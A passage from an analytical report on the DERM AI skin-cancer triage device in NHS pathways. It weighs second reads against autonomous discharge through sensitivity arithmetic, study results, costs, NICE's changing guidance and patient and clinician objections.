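| Flags | Clears | 25.5 | 1,316 | 1.9% |
| Clears | Flags | 85.5 | 2,256 | 3.7% |
| Clears | Clears | 4.5 | 5,264 | 0.1% |

If the hospital refers every patient flagged by either the AI or the clinician, it misses four or five cancers, compared with 30 for the AI alone and 90 for the clinician alone. False alarms rise to 4,136, from 2,820 for the AI alone and 1,880 for the clinician alone. If it refers only patients flagged by both, there are 564 false alarms but about 115 missed cancers. A compromise is difficult because the two groups in the middle rows, flagged by only one of the two, each have a low chance of cancer but together contain 111 cancers that a hospital would not want to miss.

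Assuming independence is optimistic, because the clinician and the AI will probably miss many of the same cancers. In the worst case, all 30 cancers that the AI misses are among the 90 that the clinician misses, and the cautious rule misses 30, the same number as the AI alone. A hospital can measure this overlap only with a paired study in which the clinicians have not seen the AI's answer.

Tschandl and colleagues provide some evidence that combining judgements improves accuracy. Single human raters were right 64.8% of the time, groups of raters 73.7% and the AI 76.9%. Combining the groups' ratings with the AI's probabilities raised accuracy to 81.0%. These are average accuracies over seven diagnoses, so they don't show how many missed cancers the combination would prevent. The result also relied on groups of raters, and hospitals won't have a group of dermatologists review every mole.

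If the hospital refers every lesion that either the clinician or the AI flags, the clinician can no longer use the AI's correct all-clear to avoid an unnecessary appointment. The dermatologists in Winkler's study used the AI's advice this way without missing a melanoma. For experts who can judge the AI's answers that well, advice may be better than a fixed rule. The rule is more attractive for inexperienced clinicians, who benefit most from the AI but are also most likely to give up a correct judgement.

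The rule also requires a clinician to look at every lesion, which is a major drawback for a hospital that hoped to discharge patients without a human reader. A hospital that already pays for a second read has someone looking at every lesion the AI clears, and it could make that check more independent just by hiding the AI's label until the reader has recorded a decision.

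## When a clinician checks the lesions the AI calls benign

A second reader sees only lesions the AI has cleared, so they can catch a missed cancer but not correct a false alarm. Compared with the AI alone, a second read can therefore only raise a pathway's sensitivity and lower its specificity. Each lesion the reader sends back also adds to the hospital's queue, so the hospital needs to know how many harmless lesions the reader sends back for each cancer they find.

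### The arithmetic of a second read

Let S be the AI's sensitivity and r the share of the AI's missed cancers that the reader catches. Then

combined sensitivity = S + (1 − S) × r

The AI flags a share S of the cancers straight away, and the reader recovers a share r of the rest. If the reader also sends back a share q of the harmless lesions the AI cleared, and the AI's own specificity is Sp, then

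combined specificity = Sp × (1 − q)

NICE's external assessors estimated that a second read raises sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. This implies an r of about 60%, because 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.98. NICE's *Committee discussion* cites two hospital trusts where readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. Nearly all the lesions DERM proposed to discharge were harmless, so q is about 40% to 50%.

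In the invented group of 10,000 referrals, the AI clears 6,610 lesions, 30 of them cancers. The reader checks all 6,610 and sends back between 2,600 and 3,300. At 45%, the results are:

| | AI alone | AI with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (of 600) | 30 | 12 |
| Harmless lesions cleared (of 9,400) | 6,580 | about 3,620 |
| Specificity | 70% | about 39% |
| Cancers per 1,000 lesions cleared | 4.5 | 3.3 |

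The clinician finds 18 more cancers, one for every 370 checks. At £17 a check, each extra cancer found costs about £6,200, before any clinic costs.

A reader who sent back 45% of the lesions at random would find 13 or 14 of the 30 cancers. On these figures, only four or five of the 18 extra cancers are due to the reader's judgement, and the rest are due to the number of lesions sent back. The number of missed cancers falls by 60%, but the risk for a patient who gets the all-clear falls by only about a quarter (last row of the table), because far fewer patients get the all-clear.

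An r of 60% is low for a dermatologist. In a Cochrane review, teledermatology had a sensitivity of 94.9%, and a reader who caught that share of DERM's misses would raise the combined sensitivity to 99.7%. A reader may catch fewer, though, because the cancers DERM misses are probably the ones that look most harmless, and the reader knows that DERM has classified them as benign.

The conclusion that readers discriminate poorly is provisional because it combines the 98% from Leicestershire with overturn rates from Birmingham and West Suffolk. If the Leicestershire readers sent back only 20% of lesions and found 60% of the missed cancers, they found three times as many as they would have by chance. Walton and colleagues warn against piecing together a pathway's accuracy from different sources, and ask for data on each step and on the whole pathway from the same patients.

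### The Leicestershire estimate

The Leicestershire figures are hard to check. Edge Health evaluated the pilot there for the local health innovation network, in a before-and-after study that NICE lists as covering 4,403 patients and 5,186 lesions. Walton and colleagues' review has a table of what the second reader and then the hospital dermatologist did with those lesions, but every number in it is redacted as confidential.

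According to the table's footnotes, nobody applied a reference standard to the lesions that the second reader discharged, or to those that the hospital dermatologist later called benign. The analysis assumed the dermatologists were right. A cancer that both DERM and the reader missed would have counted as a correct discharge, so the reader's true catch rate is probably below 60%.

Six members of staff answered the pilot's survey, according to NICE. Only one consultant (17%) agreed that lesions DERM called benign did not need a dermatologist's review, and only one (17%) felt confident that the AI could reliably tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Some staff also lacked confidence in the skills of the dermatologists who did second reads for Skin Analytics, so those reads may not have reassured them much.

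### What readers found in other hospitals

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest published results. Skin Analytics staff co-wrote the study, which covers two early versions of DERM, A and B, at the Birmingham and West Suffolk trusts between July 2021 and October 2022. The company's second reader reviewed each proposed discharge within 48 hours, using the patient's clinical information and the smartphone pictures. The hospital's dermatologists reviewed the cases the reader sent back, and sometimes also had better photographs from a proper camera.

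Another evaluation covered 9,649 patients at four NHS sites, one of them a community hub in Birmingham. The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned it, and the consultancy Unity Insights carried it out with the University of Surrey. It ran from February 2022 to April 2023, according to Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*. NIHR ARC KSS, a regional research collaboration, published the main results in *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*.

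The most recent results come from Greater Manchester, where Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) studied the first three months of DERM at their own hospital trust, starting in November 2024. Their paper, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, does not name the version of DERM.

| | Proposed discharges checked | Sent back | Cancers found | Reads per cancer |
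|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, version A | 1,561 | 583 (37%) | 12 | 130 |
| Thomas and colleagues, version B | 1,783 | 734 (41%) | 0 | – |
| NIHR ARC KSS, four sites | about 2,100 | 754 (36%) | 7 | about 300 |
| Earnshaw and colleagues | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 | 78 |

Most of the seven cancers at the four sites were BCCs. Of the four in Manchester, three were BCCs and one was an SCC. Second readers therefore do find cancers that DERM has cleared, but only a few, and mostly BCCs, the least dangerous kind.

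With version B, the second reader found no cancers among 1,783 patients, compared with the five or so expected at the invented group's rate. That difference is unlikely to be chance, so the second read was probably worth less in those months than the worked example suggests. A reader can find only cancers the AI has missed, and in Thomas and colleagues' data version B flagged all 248 known skin cancers. However, some of the patients did not yet have a final diagnosis.

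Skin Analytics later supplied NICE with data on version 3.0.1 and subsequent versions, up to November 2023. These data include 12,856 lesions that DERM had cleared and that had a final diagnosis. This time, however, 100 of the cleared lesions were cancers, including 33 melanomas and 16 SCCs. The second readers may not have found all 100, because some patients had another lesion that DERM flagged, and others may have come back later. If about a third of the reader's 18 extra cancers in the invented group were melanomas, as in these data, the fees would come to about £19,000 per melanoma.

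None of these studies shows how many cancers the readers missed. The four-site evaluation found no sign that patients who returned within six months had been wrongly discharged. This is weak reassurance, because the patients Edge Health traced in its national analysis returned after 16 months on average.

### The Manchester study's 21%

Earnshaw and colleagues conclude from the Manchester results that removing human review may be premature. They put DERM's specificity at 21%, far below the pooled 65.4%.

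Of the 1,230 lesions DERM and the hospital handled, 711 went straight to a dermatologist's clinic because of DERM's result, and a dermatologist reviewed images of the other 519 remotely. DERM had been unable to analyse the images of 208 of these, which leaves the 311 in the table. The reviewer discharged 231 of the 311 and sent 80 to clinic, where 35 had a biopsy and four proved to be cancer.

The researchers calculated specificity from the 353 lesions that had a biopsy result. A dermatologist had found each of these suspicious enough to biopsy, so the group leaves out nearly all the harmless lesions that are easy to recognise, including the 231 that both DERM and the reviewer cleared. The 21% specificity therefore applies only to lesions that a dermatologist has already decided to biopsy, and cannot be used to predict how many patients DERM would keep out of a clinic.

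The 21% figure can be roughly corrected. DERM gave an answer for 1,022 lesions, and the published percentages imply that about 148 were cancers. If the other 874 or so are counted as harmless, and if DERM had called all 311 of the reviewed lesions benign, then it called 307 of the harmless lesions benign, or about 35%. That is well above 21% but still low, partly because this count of harmless lesions includes precancerous ones, which DERM is supposed to flag.

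The study's sensitivity for DERM, 95.3%, understates the share of cancers it would have sent to clinic. The researchers counted seven misses, but DERM had labelled three of them actinic keratosis, and those patients went to clinic. DERM would have wrongly discharged only the other four, which gives a sensitivity of about 97% among the biopsied cancers. The dermatologists' sensitivity of 88.5% is also misleading, as Earnshaw and colleagues partly acknowledge. It counts only the first diagnosis the dermatologists wrote on the surgical form, even though they had arranged a biopsy for every one of these cancers.

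One of the three lesions that DERM labelled actinic keratosis was an invasive melanoma. A second read of benign results would not have caught it, because DERM had not called it benign. A hospital that sends suspected actinic keratoses to a slow routine clinic should probably have someone look at those images too.

The study also overstates how many appointments the AI saved. It counts all 274 discharges without a clinic visit, but DERM had assessed only 231 of these lesions. The other 43 were apparently lesions DERM could not read, which a dermatologist discharged from the photographs alone. A dermatologist also looked at the 231 and might have discharged many of them through ordinary teledermatology, without any AI.

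Four cancers in 311 reads is too few for a precise estimate. The true rate could be from about one in 290 to one in 30. The result supports keeping a second read while a hospital is new to DERM, as NHS England also advises, but it isn't enough to determine whether the check is worth its cost in the long run.

### Why readers send so many back

The rarity of cancer explains why so few of the returned lesions are cancers, but it doesn't explain why readers return so many lesions. Even a reader who sent back only 10% of the harmless lesions in the invented group would return about 660 of them, alongside at most 30 cancers. A reader who sends back 40% or more must be unwilling to discharge many lesions that look fairly ordinary.

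Second readers clearly send some lesions back out of caution. NIHR ARC KSS calls the second read "risk averse", and the hospitals' dermatologists discharged 307 of the 754 patients they were sent. The second reader is personally responsible for each all-clear. The reader bears almost none of the cost of sending a lesion back, because the hospital pays for the appointment, whereas a missed melanoma could lead to a legal claim. Readers also have fewer images than the hospital's dermatologists, and they probably get little feedback on which returns were worthwhile.

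Thomas and colleagues studied two versions of DERM. At Birmingham, version A marked 27% of the patients it assessed for discharge, and the newer version B marked 41%. Version B missed fewer cancers, but the second reader overturned 40% of its discharges, compared with 36% for version A. How often discharges are overturned seems to depend more on the reader's habits than on how often the AI is wrong.

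Still, caution cannot be the whole explanation, since the hospital dermatologists kept most of the returned patients under their care. With version B, they discharged 270 of the 734 and arranged surgery, a biopsy or a clinic visit for the other 464. None of the 464 had a confirmed cancer, but some will have needed treatment for something else. About 7% of the lesions that version B cleared turned out to be precancerous or unusual moles. Even if the reader sent back every one of these, they would make up only about a sixth of the returns.

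DERM also recognises only a few benign conditions, and a patient may have a cyst or an inflamed patch that is not cancer but still needs a doctor. West Suffolk's return rates, at 48% to 49%, were higher than Birmingham's, and its hospital dermatologists discharged fewer of the returned patients. West Suffolk's patients were older, so they may have had more sun damage that needed treating.

The published data don't include the readers' reasons for returning patients to the urgent pathway. A hospital could ask its readers to record, for each return, whether they suspect cancer, think the patient needs other treatment or can't judge from the picture. Only the patients with suspected cancer and some of those whose pictures can't be judged need an urgent appointment. If many of the returned patients need other treatment, the hospital could send them to a routine clinic or back to their GP with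 a diagnosis. This would keep most of the second read's protection and take up far fewer urgent appointments.

### What the second read costs

Besides the £30 assessment and the £17 second read, NICE's *The technologies* lists an £8.20 charge per referral if NHS staff review the case on the company's platform. Hospitals that share their biopsy results get a £2.30 discount.

For the invented group, 6,610 second reads cost about £112,000. The hospital's dermatologists then review the 2,975 lesions that come back. If they discharge 36% of them from the images, as in Thomas and colleagues' hospitals, about 1,900 patients go on to a clinic. Skin Analytics' economic model prices an image review at £25 and a first clinic appointment at £142. At those prices, the second reads, image reviews and appointments cost about £457,000 in total, or £25,000 for each extra cancer found, not counting biopsies.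 If some patients needed the appointment anyway, this overstates the cost of the second read.

*Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, from the company Skin Analytics, gives lower figures. It claims that a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. At £17 each, £60,000 pays for roughly 3,500 reads, far fewer than in the invented group because DERM clears fewer referrals in practice. If 900 appointments result from those reads, about a quarter of reads lead to an appointment. The share was 26% in Thomas and colleagues' data for version B, so the claim looks plausible. But it counts all the appointments as savings, including those for patients who needed treatment.

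Skin Analytics also built a model of lifetime costs and health with the Exeter Test Group, an academic team. The model measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Walton and colleagues received a report on the model but not the working model.

| Company model, per patient | DERM with a second read | DERM alone | Teledermatology without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
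| Discharged before a clinic visit | 15.7% | 36.9% | 30.9% |
| Cost up to the first consultation | about £172 | about £118 | about £146 |
| Lifetime cost | £465.84 | £445.09 | £472.11 |
| QALYs | 11.1925 | 11.1917 | 11.1886 |

Under the company's own assumptions, DERM with a second read discharges half as many patients as a dermatologist reading photographs without AI, and costs £26 more up to the first consultation. A hospital that buys DERM to relieve its clinics but keeps the second read could therefore end up with busier clinics than if it had used teledermatology without AI. The model assumed a very low specificity for teledermatology, 35%, so a good teledermatology service would compare even more favourably with DERM. However, the £172 figure may be too high because it doesn't account for the hospital being able to overrule the second reader after reviewing the images.

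The second read adds £20.75 in costs and 0.0008 QALYs per patient, equivalent to about seven hours of full health. This is £24,655 per QALY, which is borderline value for money by NICE's usual standards. The estimate is fragile because, as Walton and colleagues point out, a missed BCC in this model has no health consequences and saves the cost of treatment. Most of the cancers that second readers find seem to be BCCs, so the model counts much of their useful work as an added cost with no health benefit.

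The four-site evaluation had a different result for health. According to its summary, removing the second read slightly lowered costs and slightly improved health at every site. A health gain from removing a safety check is surprising, and may reflect fewer people waiting anxiously for an appointment or having unnecessary procedures. The evaluators had little data on the effects of missed cancers and called this part of their work broadly inconclusive. The two models give opposite results on whether a second read makes patients better or worse off, and neither should be the basis for deciding whether to keep it.

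The evaluators' estimates of financial return are easier to interpret, though they compare each pathway with face-to-face care. In hospitals, DERM with a second read returned £1.70 for every £1 spent, which could rise to £2.00 without the second read. In the community hub, removing the second read would lower the return from £1.10 to £1.00. Teledermatology without DERM had a potential return of £2.50, but the data came mainly from the best services, which probably inflated the estimate. According to a Skin Analytics leaflet, Edge Health found that the Leicestershire pilot returned £1.05 per £1 and noted that the cost of the second read had lowered this figure.

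NICE has also published a spreadsheet that lets hospitals estimate costs from their own data. Skin Analytics says in *NICE Resource Impact Tool* that the spreadsheet shows autonomous DERM saving more than any other model of care. NICE is more cautious in its *Resource impact summary report* and asks for further evidence on how DERM affects both urgent and routine clinics.

Second reads are also limited by the supply of dermatologists. The company's second readers are consultant dermatologists, who are already in short supply, and NIHR ARC KSS notes that a national rollout with a second read would need to take this into account. English hospitals record about 60,000 outcomes a month on the urgent skin pathway. If DERM cleared 35% of those patients, as the company's figures imply, second readers would have about 250,000 cases a year to check. At five minutes each, that would take 21,000 hours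 of consultants' time a year, not counting the time hospitals' own dermatologists would spend on patients sent back to them.

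## When patients are discharged on the AI result alone

Once a hospital drops the second read, any cancer that DERM clears leaves the urgent pathway without a clinician having looked at it. This would have happened to the four cancers that a reader caught in Earnshaw and colleagues' Manchester study. Dropping the read saves the hospital the reader's fee and many appointments. Whether that justifies the risk depends first on how accurate DERM is by itself, which most of its published studies measured.

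### DERM's accuracy by itself

The pooled sensitivity of 96.1% and specificity of 65.4% come from lesions that DERM assessed between April 2022 and September 2023 at two NHS trusts, one in Birmingham and one in London (Chelsea and Westminster). Skin Analytics gave its data on these lesions to Walton and colleagues. For lesions judged harmless, the reference standard was usually a dermatologist's diagnosis.

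Walton and colleagues used the same data to estimate that, without a second reader, DERM would discharge 52.3% of the lesions it assessed. It would wrongly discharge 0.8% of all lesions. Most of these would be BCCs, and wrongly discharged melanomas or SCCs would make up 0.2% of all lesions. The 0.8% is higher than the 0.3% in the invented group mainly because about 18% of the lesions in this data were cancers or Bowen's disease, compared with 6% in the invented group.

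The other half of the lesions would go to a dermatologist, most of them urgently. About 85% of the urgent referrals would not need to be urgent. Some of these would be BCCs that DERM had labelled as something more serious, but most would be neither cancer nor Bowen's disease. Autonomous DERM could therefore make the urgent queue much shorter, but most people in it would still not have a dangerous cancer.

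### Two comparisons with dermatologists

Skin Analytics staff led both of the main studies that compared DERM with dermatologists. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) reports DERM-003, a study of 572 patients recruited at dermatology clinics in four NHS trusts. A dermatologist had already found each lesion suspicious. Staff photographed each lesion with three different phones, and version 3 of DERM analysed the pictures after the study ended.

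The study missed both of its main targets, to show an AUC above 0.9 for SCC and for BCC. The results were close to 0.9 but not convincingly above it. With pictures from an iPhone 11, DERM had a sensitivity of 96.0% for cancer and a specificity of 45.0%, compared with 93.8% and 77.4% for the clinicians.

The clinicians' sensitivity understates how well they managed the cancers because, as in the Manchester study, it counts only the diagnosis they wrote down. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians referred the cancers for biopsy anyway. Their specificity is overstated. About half of the harmless lesions had no biopsy, and the clinician's own diagnosis was the reference standard for those, so it was correct by definition. If all their mistakes were among the 160 or so harmless lesions that did have a biopsy, their specificity on those was about 54%.

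DERM-005 is closer to the way hospitals use DERM, because GPs had referred the patients and no dermatologist had seen them first. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) compared DERM with the established teledermatology service at Chelsea and Westminster between February 2020 and August 2021. The dermatologists did not see DERM's results. The main analysis covered 789 lesions, of which 67 were cancers, including only eight melanomas.

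Marsden and colleagues had set DERM to match the sensitivity they expected of dermatologists, about 91%, but the dermatologists reached 97.0%. At the more cautious thresholds that NHS hospitals were using at the time, DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0% and a specificity of 73.3%, compared with a specificity of 71.9% for the dermatologists. It flagged all eight melanomas but would have cleared four BCCs.

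The dermatologists missed two cancers and DERM missed four, a difference that chance could easily explain. But DERM's misses were more serious, because it called all four cancers benign and an autonomous pathway would have discharged the patients. The dermatologists' two misses appear to be BCCs that they sent to a routine clinic, where a doctor would still have seen them.

The study could not detect cancers that dermatologists missed in patients they discharged, because those patients had no further tests. Their lesions included 35 that DERM, at its live thresholds, classified as cancer. The study counts all 35 as DERM's false alarms, though some may have been cancers that the dermatologist missed.

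Skin Analytics now makes a much stronger claim. *Evidence-Based Evolution*, a slide presentation by Dovey, the company's commercial director, puts DERM's sensitivity for melanoma at 98.7% and that of experienced dermatologists at 85.7%. The first figure comes from NHS pathways in one quarter of 2024 and the second from a meta-analysis of other researchers' studies, so the 13-point gap may largely reflect different patients and different ways of looking for missed melanomas. In DERM-005, where DERM and dermatologists assessed the same lesions, the dermatologists sent all eight melanomas for biopsy or to a specialist cancer clinic.

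### Why specificity ranges from 42% to 73%

A hospital trying to predict its workload will find that DERM's reported specificity varies widely, although its sensitivity hardly does. In April, HealthDay (2026) reported a trial by Skin Analytics of a product called DERM+, in which a doctor had already selected every patient's lesion for biopsy. Its specificity was 24.4%, lower than in the earlier studies. DERM+ caught all 102 SCCs, 99.2% of BCCs and 93.7% of the 126 melanomas, missing eight.

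| Study | Who selected the lesions | Share that were cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, study thresholds | GPs | 8% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| DERM-005, live thresholds | GPs | 8% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| DERM-003, Samsung S10 | Dermatologists | 44% | 94.9% | 54.5% |
| DERM-003, iPhone 11 | Dermatologists | 44% | 96.0% | 45.0% |
| DERM-003, iPhone 6S | Dermatologists | 44% | 95.7% | 41.6% |
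| DERM+ | Doctors arranging a biopsy | 52% | 93.7% to 100%, by cancer type | 24.4% |

Much of the variation comes from differences in which harmless lesions each study included. In DERM-003, dermatologists had already filtered out many of the easy ones, and selecting lesions for biopsy, as in the Manchester study, removes even more. Dovey's slides show the same effect in the company's NHS data, where DERM cleared 79% of all benign lesions but only 24% of those with a biopsy. The 24.4% for DERM+ is therefore no reason to think it is worse than DERM, and the 41.6% from DERM-003 is a poor guide to results in a GP referral queue.

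Performance also depends on the threshold. In DERM-005, switching from the study thresholds to those in live use detected two more cancers but lowered specificity by ten percentage points on the same images.

DERM's specificity also depends on how a false alarm is defined. DERM-005 counted a label of Bowen's disease or actinic keratosis as negative, because neither is an invasive cancer. In an NHS pathway, a patient with either label goes to a dermatologist. If these labels are counted as positive, DERM's specificity at the live thresholds falls from 73% to about 67%, which is the more useful figure for planning clinics.

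In DERM-003, the choice of phone alone changed specificity by up to 13 points. DERM gave the same label to pictures of the same lesion from the two iPhones only 73% of the time, and agreement between either iPhone and the Samsung was about 61%. Many of these disagreements probably involved scores just either side of a threshold. Even so, an autonomous service should test a new phone before using it, because no reader will notice if the results change.

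### DermDx

A British hospital study also tested a rival product, DermDx. According to DermEngine's *Can AI help skin cancer pathways maintain high sensitivity* (2026), a post by the team behind the product, DermDx flagged 296 of 298 cancers among 1,024 lesions from a suspected skin cancer pathway. The study was blinded, and DermDx is intended to support clinicians rather than discharge patients by itself.

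DermDx had a higher sensitivity than DERM, at 99.3%, but called only 26.7% of the lesions low-risk, which implies a specificity of about 37%. With the same accuracy in the invented group of 10,000 referrals, DermDx would miss about four cancers and raise around 5,900 false alarms, compared with 30 and 2,820 for the AI in that example. MetaOptima, which makes DermDx, seems to have chosen a more cautious threshold. The results don't show which product is better at telling cancers from harmless lesions, because 29% of the lesions in this study were cancers and the harmless ones may have been unusually difficult to classify.

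### Results from live autonomous use

The studies so far describe what DERM would have done. At a dermatology congress in Vienna that ended on 3 October, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented results from two hospital sites where an AI actually discharged patients. HealthDay (2026) reported the results and described the software only as a class III device, but it is almost certainly DERM. The skincare brand La Roche-Posay partly funded the study.

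The two sites managed 8,391 patients through the autonomous pathway, and 86% consented to an automated decision.

| Share of patients | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI result allowed discharge | 37% | 32% |
| Discharged on the AI result | 31% | 25% |
| Discharged by a teledermatologist | 24% | 25% |

Refusals may explain most of the gap between the first two rows. If people who refused were as likely as everyone else to get a benign result, an 86% consent rate would reduce 37% to about 32%, and 32% to 27–28%. A hospital should plan with the second row, which is well below the 52% Walton and colleagues estimated for eligible lesions.

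About half of all patients avoided a clinic visit. The AI discharged a little over half of these patients without a dermatologist looking at their pictures, and teledermatologists discharged the rest.

Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. The lower rate is an improvement if the pathway found as many cancers per thousand referrals as before, but HealthDay did not report whether it did. The comparison also does not separate the effect of teledermatology from that of the AI.

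Routine follow-up fell to 12%, from 27% with standard teledermatology. At these two sites, autonomous discharge apparently didn't just move patients from the urgent queue to the routine one, which clinicians had told NICE might happen. However, some discharged patients may have gone back to their GPs and been referred again later.

Thomas and her colleagues estimate that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time, or about 20 minutes per patient, compared with face-to-face care. They describe this as a 62% gain in capacity. A hospital that already uses teledermatology would gain less.

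### How the hospitals looked for missed cancers

According to HealthDay, false negatives were rare and the researchers identified no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". HealthDay does not report how long the follow-up was or how the researchers looked for adverse outcomes, so it is hard to judge how reassuring this is.

The AI discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 people. At the invented group's rate of 4.5 cancers per 1,000 cleared lesions, about ten of them would have had a cancer. Based on Walton and colleagues' data, two or three of these cancers would be melanomas or SCCs and the rest mostly BCCs. If the current version catches 98% of cancers, the total would be closer to four.

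Few of these would be found quickly. BCCs grow slowly, and the returning patients in Edge Health's analysis came back after 16 months on average. A year without a known adverse outcome is therefore roughly what one would expect even if the AI had missed ten cancers.

The company's own monitoring has the same weakness on a larger scale. For December 2023 to November 2025, Skin Analytics reports a sensitivity of 98% on 9,742 skin cancers and 97% on 1,889 melanomas. At 97%, DERM failed to identify between 50 and 65 known melanomas as melanoma, though it may have flagged some under another suspicious label. The company's NPV of 99.9% for melanoma also passes Edge Health's undemanding 99% benchmark.

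These figures include only cancers that somebody found, so DERM's reported sensitivity could rise as more hospitals drop the second reader, even if the software does not improve.

### Discharge rates at the same hospital

Comparing hospitals mixes the effect of the pathway with differences in their patients and dermatologists. Dovey gives figures for two trusts that have used DERM in more than one way.

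| | Teledermatology alone | DERM with a second read | Autonomous DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea and Westminster, "capacity gains" | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| West Suffolk, discharge rate | – | 11% | 22% |
| West Suffolk, face-to-face visits avoided | – | 65% | 73% |

At Chelsea and Westminster, adding DERM with a second read gained 17 points, and removing the second reader gained another ten. If these figures are right, the trust got most of the benefit while a clinician was still checking every discharge. They also contradict the company's economic model, in which DERM with a second read discharged only half as many patients as teledermatology alone.

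However, the slide doesn't define the percentages. In DERM-005, teledermatologists at the same trust kept about two-thirds of lesions out of biopsy and urgent clinics, far more than 31%. The 31% may therefore count only patients the teledermatologists discharged outright, and it is unclear whether the other two figures count the same thing.

Discharge rates can exaggerate the benefit of autonomous use. At West Suffolk, the discharge rate doubled, but the share of patients who avoided a face-to-face visit rose by only eight percentage points. This was because, with a second read, hospital dermatologists had already been keeping many of the returned patients out of the clinic by reviewing their pictures.

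The 22% and 11% on the slide may not describe live autonomous use. They match rounded figures from data that Thomas and colleagues collected at West Suffolk in 2022, when every discharge still had a second read. Walton and colleagues report that DERM judged 21.6% of those cases non-malignant and the second reader discharged 10.7%. The 22% could be a projection of what DERM would have discharged by itself, and would then not account for people who refuse an automated decision.

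### How NICE changed its recommendation

NICE's committee met in January 2024 to consider the assessment by Walton and colleagues. In the draft it sent out for consultation, NICE called for more research on DERM's sensitivity compared with good teledermatology, on how many lesions it could assess and on its accuracy in black and brown skin. It also noted that a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma meant that 1 in 20 melanomas could be wrongly discharged.

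The final guidance, in May 2025, allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects evidence. The accuracy data had changed very little, but a challenge to how NICE had reached its decision went to a resolution panel and changed the outcome.

Under NICE's framework for early assessments of this kind, the committee should consider users' views, the likely benefits and risks while evidence is being collected, and whether safeguards could make the technology safe to use in the meantime. The panel decided that the committee had not followed this framework and would have recommended DERM if it had. NICE then changed the recommendation.

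The panel relied on two benefits that are less certain than they sound. The first, that DERM would not miss more cancers than dermatologists, rests on overlapping confidence intervals in DERM-003 and DERM-005. The second, that autonomous DERM could roughly halve referrals to a dermatologist, was not estimated against a teledermatology service, although the committee had noted that a good one would also reduce face-to-face appointments. In making the recommendation, NICE accepted the risk for a limited period and under conditions, but it did not establish that DERM alone is as safe as a dermatologist.

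NICE's *Recommendations* require a clinician's review for people with black or brown skin and regular monitoring of DERM's performance. For everyone else, a hospital can use a second read as one of several extra safeguards "when necessary". The company must organise funding for the new evidence, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if the evidence is not being collected.

The special condition reflects how little data there is on darker skin. Walton and colleagues found that Thomas and colleagues' study included only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis in people with the two darkest skin types. DERM correctly flagged the three that needed attention (a BCC, a case of Bowen's disease and an actinic keratosis), but three lesions are too few to establish its sensitivity in these patients.

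NHS England's advice to consider starting with a second read is more cautious than NICE's. A second read gives a hospital time to find problems with its photography and measure its own rate of missed cancers while someone can still correct the errors. The 18 trusts in the South East that are due to start using DERM this autumn could do this together. If they moved to autonomous use at different times, in random order, they could also run the stepped-wedge comparison that NICE once described as ideal, at little extra cost. This would only be possible before all 18 had switched.

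### Objections from patients and clinicians

The 86% consent rate suggests that most patients will accept an automated decision, but surveys show less enthusiasm for it. Kawsar, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Patient perspectives of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, surveyed people who took part in DERM-005. According to Walton and colleagues' summary of the 266 replies, patients were positive about AI that helps doctors and more cautious about AI that replaces a dermatologist. Most would still rather have a computer assess their lesion than wait weeks to see a dermatologist in person. None had been discharged on a DERM result, because the study did not share those results, so their answers were hypothetical.

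In Winkler's German study of a different AI, almost 98% of patients wanted an expert physician's opinion as well as the AI's. This is compatible with high consent, because a person may prefer a dermatologist and still accept the AI if it gives an answer sooner. The consent rate doesn't show how many patients made that compromise. The hospital also has to keep enough dermatologist time to assess the 14% who refuse.

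The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face examination and worried about missed cancers. They also thought people might not trust an all-clear from a computer and would go back to their GP. If many did, some of the work would move to general practice. NICE's draft added that older people and those with several lesions may find it hard to monitor their own skin after discharge.

Clinicians pointed out that DERM assesses only the lesions in the photographs, whereas a dermatologist who sees a patient in person can examine the whole body and may find a melanoma that the GP had not noticed. Better software would not solve this problem, but the experts who advised NICE conceded that busy clinics can't currently do full examinations. Teledermatology also assesses only photographed lesions, so the problem is a stronger argument against relying on photographs than against the AI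 in particular. It matters most for older patients and those with many lesions, who are the most likely to have another cancer elsewhere.

Clinicians' opinions also depend on how much evidence they expect to see. The consultants in Leicestershire had little confidence in DERM's all-clears. The 18 professionals interviewed for the four-site evaluation broadly accepted DERM and could imagine eventually dropping the second read if the data supported it.

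### The people who are waiting

The main reply to these objections is that keeping a human check also harms patients, though those patients are harder to identify. NICE notes that 441,000 people in England were waiting for dermatology care in July 2024, and only 63% were within the 18-week target. At least ten trusts had no consultant dermatologist in 2021.

Some of the people waiting have cancer, and others have painful conditions such as psoriasis. Marsden and colleagues cite national data in which 25% of melanomas came from non-urgent dermatology referrals. Skin Analytics told NICE that non-urgent patients may wait up to a year, and that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more often placed on non-urgent waiting lists.

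Suppose that 150 of the 600 cancers in the invented group are melanomas. DERM alone would miss seven or eight of them, and a second reader who caught 60% of those would find four or five. If a quarter of all melanomas are in the routine queue, about 50 more would be waiting there. Dropping the second reader would therefore wrongly reassure four or five more people with melanoma, but it might allow about 50 others to be seen sooner.

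The benefit to those 50 depends on how much sooner they are seen. Skin Analytics estimates that dropping the second read frees about 900 appointments per 10,000 urgent referrals. Nationally there are roughly two routine dermatology referrals for every three urgent ones, so 900 appointments would cover about 13% of the routine patients referred over the same period. That could shorten a long queue considerably over a year or two if the hospital gives all the appointments to routine patients. If urgent referrals rise and urgent patients take those appointments instead, the 50 people wait as long as before and the four or five are still discharged with a melanoma.

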